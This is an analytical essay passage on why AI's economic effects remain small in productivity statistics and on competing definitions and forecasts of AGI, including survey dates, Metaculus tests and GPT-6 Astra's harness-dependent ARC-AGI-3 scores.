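
The third explanation is that firms get little from a new technology until they change how they work. The usual example is electricity. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, electric motors date from the 1880s, but they didn't make factories much more productive until the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left the machines along the same drive shafts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the factory around the flow of work.

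Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias), Robin Hanson classes AI as a general-purpose technology, or "GPT", and expects it to take decades too, because firms will again have to reorganise and invest in other things that make it useful.

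Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. One year, ten of them redesign the work around AI instead of making units, so output falls to 90. The next year all 100 make units again, and output rises to 110. Official figures show productivity falling by 10% and then rising by 22%, although the lasting gain is 10%. The figures mislead because they include the ten workers' hours but don't count the new way of working as an investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because productivity on a graph dips before it rises.

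A dip is weak evidence that a rise will follow, because a firm that wastes its money on AI will also spend more without producing more. *Uspeh umetne inteligence še ni uspeh gospodarstva*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, gives the same caution about delays in general. It also cites research by the European Investment Bank, which found that AI raised labour productivity, especially at medium-sized and large firms, and that part of the improvement was linked to additional investment. That fits the J-curve, but larger firms may simply have more work that suits AI.

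#### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will follow this historical pattern. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, so they still predict large effects. They expect most of the delay to come in the later stages, as people adopt AI products and organisations adapt to them. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades".

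Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that they also think research depends on what people learn from using AI, so slow adoption holds back the technology itself. *AI 2027* assumes nearly the opposite, that AI systems can improve one another inside a laboratory with little input from the outside world. The mathematical results of 2026 favour *AI 2027* on this point, because the models became much better at proving theorems without any reorganisation of mathematics. But mathematics is unusual in that software can check the answers, whereas a system that manages a hospital ward would have to learn from mistakes made with real patients.

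In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but thinks they wrongly use it to play down AI's impact. She also points out that they describe their essay as stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. That makes their view hard to test, since almost any pace of change short of an explosion could fit a process that takes "decades".

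Others doubt that AI's economic effects will be as slow as electricity's. Hanson quotes the management researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to have faster effects because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that a firm needs much more than access and ease of use to profit from AI. The adoption figures partly support both views. Millions of people began using AI within a few years, but most firms use it for only a few functions. Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth* reports that the OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, sees "a large gap between exposure and actual use".

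New firms could shorten the delay because they have no old procedures to replace. One of Hanson's readers suggested that AI might also do some of the reorganising itself, but thought this was a long way off. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, instead blames firms' choices, arguing that the boom won't show up in productivity data until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it.

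### Official statistics miss or delay the gains

The gains may already exist without appearing in GDP, which mostly counts what people pay for. If someone translates a letter with a free chatbot instead of paying a translator $100, GDP falls by $100 even though the letter still gets translated. If they would never have paid a translator, GDP doesn't change, although they are better off.

Economic statistics can also miss improvements in quality. Carollo and colleagues find that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because companies have added AI features. Suppose a subscription goes from $100 to $120 because it now includes an AI assistant. Real output rises by 20% if statisticians treat the extra $20 as payment for a better product, but doesn't change if they treat it as inflation. The unmeasured investment in the J-curve is a similar problem, except that it corrects itself later,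 when the new ways of working start to produce results.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that GDP may not capture all the benefits of AI. Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, argues that we can't tell from economic theory alone how full automation would affect GDP growth if it also brought new goods. Measured GDP growth could stay ordinary even if people's lives improved enormously.

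Today's figures are much harder to explain by measurement error. American GDP is about $30 trillion, so hiding one percentage point of growth a year would require uncounted benefits to grow by $300 billion every year, or roughly $900 per person. Free search engines, maps and encyclopedias existed before AI, so measurement errors can hide an acceleration only if they have grown since then. Most firms in the four-country survey of executives also reported that AI had no effect on their own productivity, and their answers don't depend on how governments calculate GDP. Poor measurement could still hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, which may be as much as AI has contributed so far.

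If this explanation is right, the gap should persist even after AI is in everyday use and firms have adapted to it. How people spend their time and money would then be a better measure of the gains than GDP.

### There is no unusual delay

The last explanation is that it is too early to expect large economic effects from AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, only three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. They think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come. As late as August 2025, the best models had only an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person about three and a half hours, so firms have had little more than a year to learn how to use anything better.

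AI has spread quickly compared with earlier technologies. Electricity took about forty years to transform factories. Bick, Blandin and Deming, who surveyed American workers, found that people took up generative AI faster than they had taken up personal computers or the internet. AI companies' revenue has risen faster than even enthusiasts forecast.

These comparisons make AI look better than it should. To use electricity, a factory owner had to buy motors and wiring, but an office worker with a computer can open ChatGPT for free. One would therefore expect people to take up AI sooner and AI to affect productivity after a shorter delay. User counts also overstate how much of people's work involves AI.

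This explanation fits the evidence so far, but it would also fit almost any new technology with small effects. Testing it requires a date by which larger effects should appear. Goldman Sachs expected a measurable effect on GDP from 2027. If AI's share of working hours keeps rising and productivity growth still hasn't changed by the early 2030s, it will be hard to maintain that the effects are on schedule.

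### Could much better AI remove the limits?

Some people in AI companies expect the delay to end in a burst of growth. The economists Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, who has suggested 10% to 15% a year, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested 30% or more. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

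They advise people to think about the level of income before its growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years would feel like an enormous change to Americans, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

Nothing in standard growth theory rules this out. Normally, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are only so many workers to operate them. If machines can replace the workers too, that limit disappears, and even a textbook model can produce explosive growth. But Moll and Imas list five things that would all have to happen:

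- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to scarce goods or services that still need people.
- Someone can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

These five conditions overlap. For example, if AI could do every kind of work, fewer services would still need people. But failing to meet any one of them could keep growth below 10%. Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is safer than their claim, because growth of 12% would disprove the claim but not lose them the bet.

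The strongest reply is that automated research would remove the other limits. If AI could do all the work of scientists and engineers, it could invent machines for the tasks people still do, and each invention would make the next one easier. Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their model. In the version based on the computer industry, incomes grow without limit before 2060 if no essential task always needs a person.

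That condition matters a lot. If 5% of tasks always need people, doing the other 95% infinitely well makes output only about 3.6 times as large when σ is 0.3. Growth later slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes another economist, Ben Jones, who similarly argued that the better technologies get, the more we struggle with whatever they don't do.

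Research has weak links too. Charles Jones notes that computers can do matrix calculations very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. AI took over some of that work in 2026, though Alpöge still chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, whereas a new drug has to go through trials in patients, and a faster model can't shorten a two-year trial to a week. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks such bottlenecks are the main reason the two camps disagree.

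### Observations that would separate the explanations

Small effects in national statistics fit all five explanations, so another year of such effects would do little to distinguish between them. The observations in the table would be more informative.

| Observation | Explanation it would favour | Why the others fit less well |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hand whole jobs to AI within months of a fall in error rates, without changing much else | Tests measure less than jobs require | If reorganisation were the main obstacle, this would take years |
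| AI gets much faster and cheaper at the work it already does, but output rises only when it takes over new steps | The remaining human steps limit output | If the delay were only a matter of time, output would keep rising as people used AI more |
| New firms built around AI produce far more per worker than old firms in the same trade with the same models | Firms must reorganise first | Errors and human steps would hold back both kinds of firm |
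| Better measures of free services, quality and investment add about a percentage point a year to past growth | Official statistics miss or delay the gains | The others imply that large gains haven't happened yet |
| Productivity growth rises by 2030, roughly in step with the hours people spend using AI | There is no unusual delay | The others allow heavy use with little gain for longer |

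## Where to draw the line for general AI

The most dramatic growth forecasts assume AI that can do nearly every kind of work, usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently.

### Two dates for almost the same event

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked about general AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence is reached when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The table includes dates from the survey rounds before and after 2023.

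| | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (latest round) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

The survey's forecast is an even chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047, and an even chance that they will be able to do every occupation by 2116, 69 years later. These dates seem inconsistent. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the chance of that by 2047 should also be at least even.

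Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest several reasons. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That can't explain much of the gap unless respondents thought a lasting disruption quite likely. The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when machines could take over every occupation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about automating surgery may well give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in the abstract.

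Respondents may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or assumed that machines had to have already replaced the workers. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", but it is easy to overlook. Sarma and colleagues, in their report on AGI forecasting, describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment. If specialists can misread the question, some respondents probably did too.

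The 2047 date combines answers to the two forms of question described earlier, which separately gave waits of 17 years (to 2040) and 34 years (to 2057). Perhaps the longer wait seemed normal to the second group because their question mentioned a date 50 years ahead. But the form of the question doesn't explain why forecasts moved earlier between surveys, because even 34 years is shorter than the 37-year wait in the combined 2022 forecast.

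### Metaculus's list of tests

One way to define general AI is to list tests that a system must pass. Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI will become publicly known. To count, a system must be able to:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person;
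- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

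A single "unified" system has to do all of this. The rules, which the software designer Andy Matuschak quotes in his notes, exclude a set of separate programs specialised for each task. But *None of these indicators actually imply*, a forum comment on the question, points out that someone could train a single language model further on just these tasks. That model would satisfy the rules without being any more general, and might even get worse at everything else.

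When a trader opened the betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus crowd's forecast date for weak AGI was 18 October 2025. No system had qualified by then, and by July 2026 the forecast had moved to August 2028. Over the same period, AI saturated or nearly saturated several benchmarks that had seemed much harder than a school mathematics exam.

Part of the delay would arise in any forecast as time passes without the event. Suppose forecasters give it a 30% chance each year. The chance that it hasn't happened after two years is 0.7², or 49%, so the median wait is about two years. If a year passes without it, the median wait is still about two years, so the forecast date moves a year later even though nobody has changed their mind about the pace of AI.

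The rules probably account for much of the rest, because Olympiad medals and FrontierMath scores don't count towards any of the four conditions. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor, that AI had met three of them by February 2026. He said GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But the rules require a single model to meet all four conditions. A trader in the 2025 market gave the Atari game and this "unified system" rule as reasons to bet against it.

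*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest condition because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the system fail. Someone also has to organise the tests, and an AI company has little to gain from running its newest model on a 1980s game under a strict limit on playing time. The Metaculus date is therefore partly a forecast of when someone will run the tests. A stricter Metaculus question, which includes physical assembly, had a date of October 2032 as of July 2026.

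### Occupations, abilities and economic value

The Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel a definition of general AI based on occupations. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The standard is human performance in 2025, so it won't rise if people get better with AI's help. Running the system must also cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

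This standard is demanding because failing in a single occupation is enough to miss it. A footnote in the same account of the survey gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. That definition requires more skill but in fewer jobs, so the two definitions could give different dates.

The panel question asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and for the year if they did, so it addressed when such a system would exist only indirectly. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

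People often quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but it applies only if the panel agrees at some point this century. The overall chance of agreement by 2050 is roughly

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and by 2065 it is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. An even chance therefore comes in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the median answers to separate questions don't have to fit together.

The panel's verdict can settle a question that might otherwise stay open forever, but asking about it mixes a forecast about AI with one about people. A panelist who expects a qualifying system in 2035, and thinks her colleagues will take five years to accept it, should answer 2040. The institute's 2022 tournament included a similar question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median was a 1% chance by 2030 and about 21% by 2050. Company leaders announcing AGI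 in 2026 don't make the 1% forecast wrong, because the outcome depends on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare AI with a person instead of a job. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they adapt psychological tests designed for people, following the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each of ten abilities contributes up to 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27%, including 8% for general knowledge but nothing for reasoning or storing long-term memories. GPT-5 scored just under 60%.

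A total score can hide a serious weakness, because strength in one area makes up for failure in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore proposes other ways to combine the scores, including the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. GPT-4's five scores for parts of general knowledge were 100, 100, 100, 100 and 0. Their ordinary average is 80, but the paper gives a geometric mean of 6.3. The geometric mean of any list containing a zero is zero, so the 6.3 implies that the paper replaced the zero with about 0.0001. Replacing it with 1 would have given 40. It is reasonable to penalize uneven scores, but the size of the penalty here depends on an arbitrary substitute for zero.

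OpenAI's charter contains the best-known economic definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition puts no limit on the system's cost, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, pay or kinds of task. If desk work made up 40% of working hours but 60% of pay, an AI that outperformed people at all desk work but no physical work would be AGI by pay but not by hours.

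### GPT-6 Astra under the four definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" and said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Earlier in the year, R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) had quoted him describing progress toward AGI as "70 to 80% there".

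| Definition | Forecast date | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus's four tests | August 2028 | Not shown |
| The panel's occupations | 2050, if the panel agrees by 2100 | No |
| A well-educated adult's abilities | None | Probably not |
| Most economically valuable work | None | Probably not |

Astra can almost certainly pass the mathematics exam and the pronoun test, but nobody seems to have tested it on the other two Metaculus conditions. The panel's definition is easier to judge, because Astra can't be better than nearly all professionals in every non-physical occupation. Evaluators accepted its work on only 20.8% of the Remote Labor Index projects, which are non-physical jobs that ordinary freelancers had completed. It also scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

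AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra with many proposed tests and notes that several aspects of general intelligence have had no direct evaluation. Astra would probably score below 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale because of its memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies long-term memory storage as a prominent weakness of 2025 systems, and Astra still doesn't retain what it learns in one session unless other software saves it.

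The charter's definition is harder to apply. GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of paid work, would be the obvious evidence, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). The Remote Labor Index result makes it unlikely that Astra meets the definition, though that benchmark gives more weight to design and video than to the text-based work that models do best.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

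Much of the case for calling Astra general comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game.

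When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it said the test would warn of AGI's arrival, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%. Less than six months after the release, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model).

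| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

These figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. Astra did better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

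The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other models, but the 99.9% score may be fairer for comparing it with people, who remembered their earlier moves when they took the test. Still, the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness too.

OpenAI's announcement reports the 99.9% score and says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. A footnote says that two changed settings better match real-world performance. The announcement lists the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Sol got that score in the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% in that harness. In July, OpenAI had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), about Sol. Tripling Sol's 7.8% would give about 23%, so Astra's gain is very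 large in either harness.

With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that an AI might need far more moves than a person, even in games it solved.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it said saturation wouldn't prove a system was AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often doesn't. The AI researcher Toby Walsh similarly objected in Information Age (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures only how well a system adapts to new problems. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI.

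In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and was pleased that it built explicit symbolic models of the games, an approach he had long recommended. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is, and expected many failures on open-ended tasks. As far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks in a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reported that three days later he thought Astra might manage one or two.

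### Who moves the goalposts

Each time AI passes a famous test, sceptics seem to ask for a harder one. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, an article by the consultancy Forrester, accuses Marcus in particular of this. It says he helped develop the definition of general AI based on a well-educated adult, then shifted the debate to his ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence.

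Forrester has the order wrong, because Marcus agreed on the tasks almost a year before that definition appeared. But Forrester is right that some of the tasks are very hard. Three of the ten require Pulitzer-quality books, Oscar-quality screenplays and Nobel-quality discoveries, which very few well-educated adults could produce. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight tasks as strong evidence of generality, so a system would have to complete at least one of those three to meet that standard.

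The sceptics' best reply is that the tests AI passed were poor proxies for general intelligence. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus argues that people confuse good performance on particular tasks with general intelligence. GPT-4's results support his argument. By Mollick's account, it met the SAT condition, and GPT-3 had already met the pronoun condition. Yet GPT-4's time horizon on software tasks was only 3.5 minutes, and it scored 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

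Learning that a narrow system can pass a test is a good reason to give that test less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a system a 20% chance of being general, and that a general system would pass 95% of the time. If a narrow system would pass only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance of generality to

(0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05) ≈ 0.83

If narrow systems pass half the time, the same result raises the probability only to 0.32. A sceptic can abuse this reasoning by deciding after every pass that the test must have been weak. Writing down the standard beforehand limits this abuse, and the sceptics have done that fairly well. ARC Prize warned about saturation in advance, and Marcus's bet has fixed tasks and runs to the end of 2027.

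Enthusiasts also change the standard. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AI had achieved AGI. Fridman had defined AGI as AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, and Huang added that the company needn't keep its value. Fortune (2026) reports that few researchers accept that definition. To its credit, Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025, before Astra existed. But its first stage of AGI only requires AI to work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is too narrow to count as general.

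Huang said again in September that AGI had arrived, this time because of Astra. According to AGI Society, neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a threshold, so no later result could show that either was wrong.
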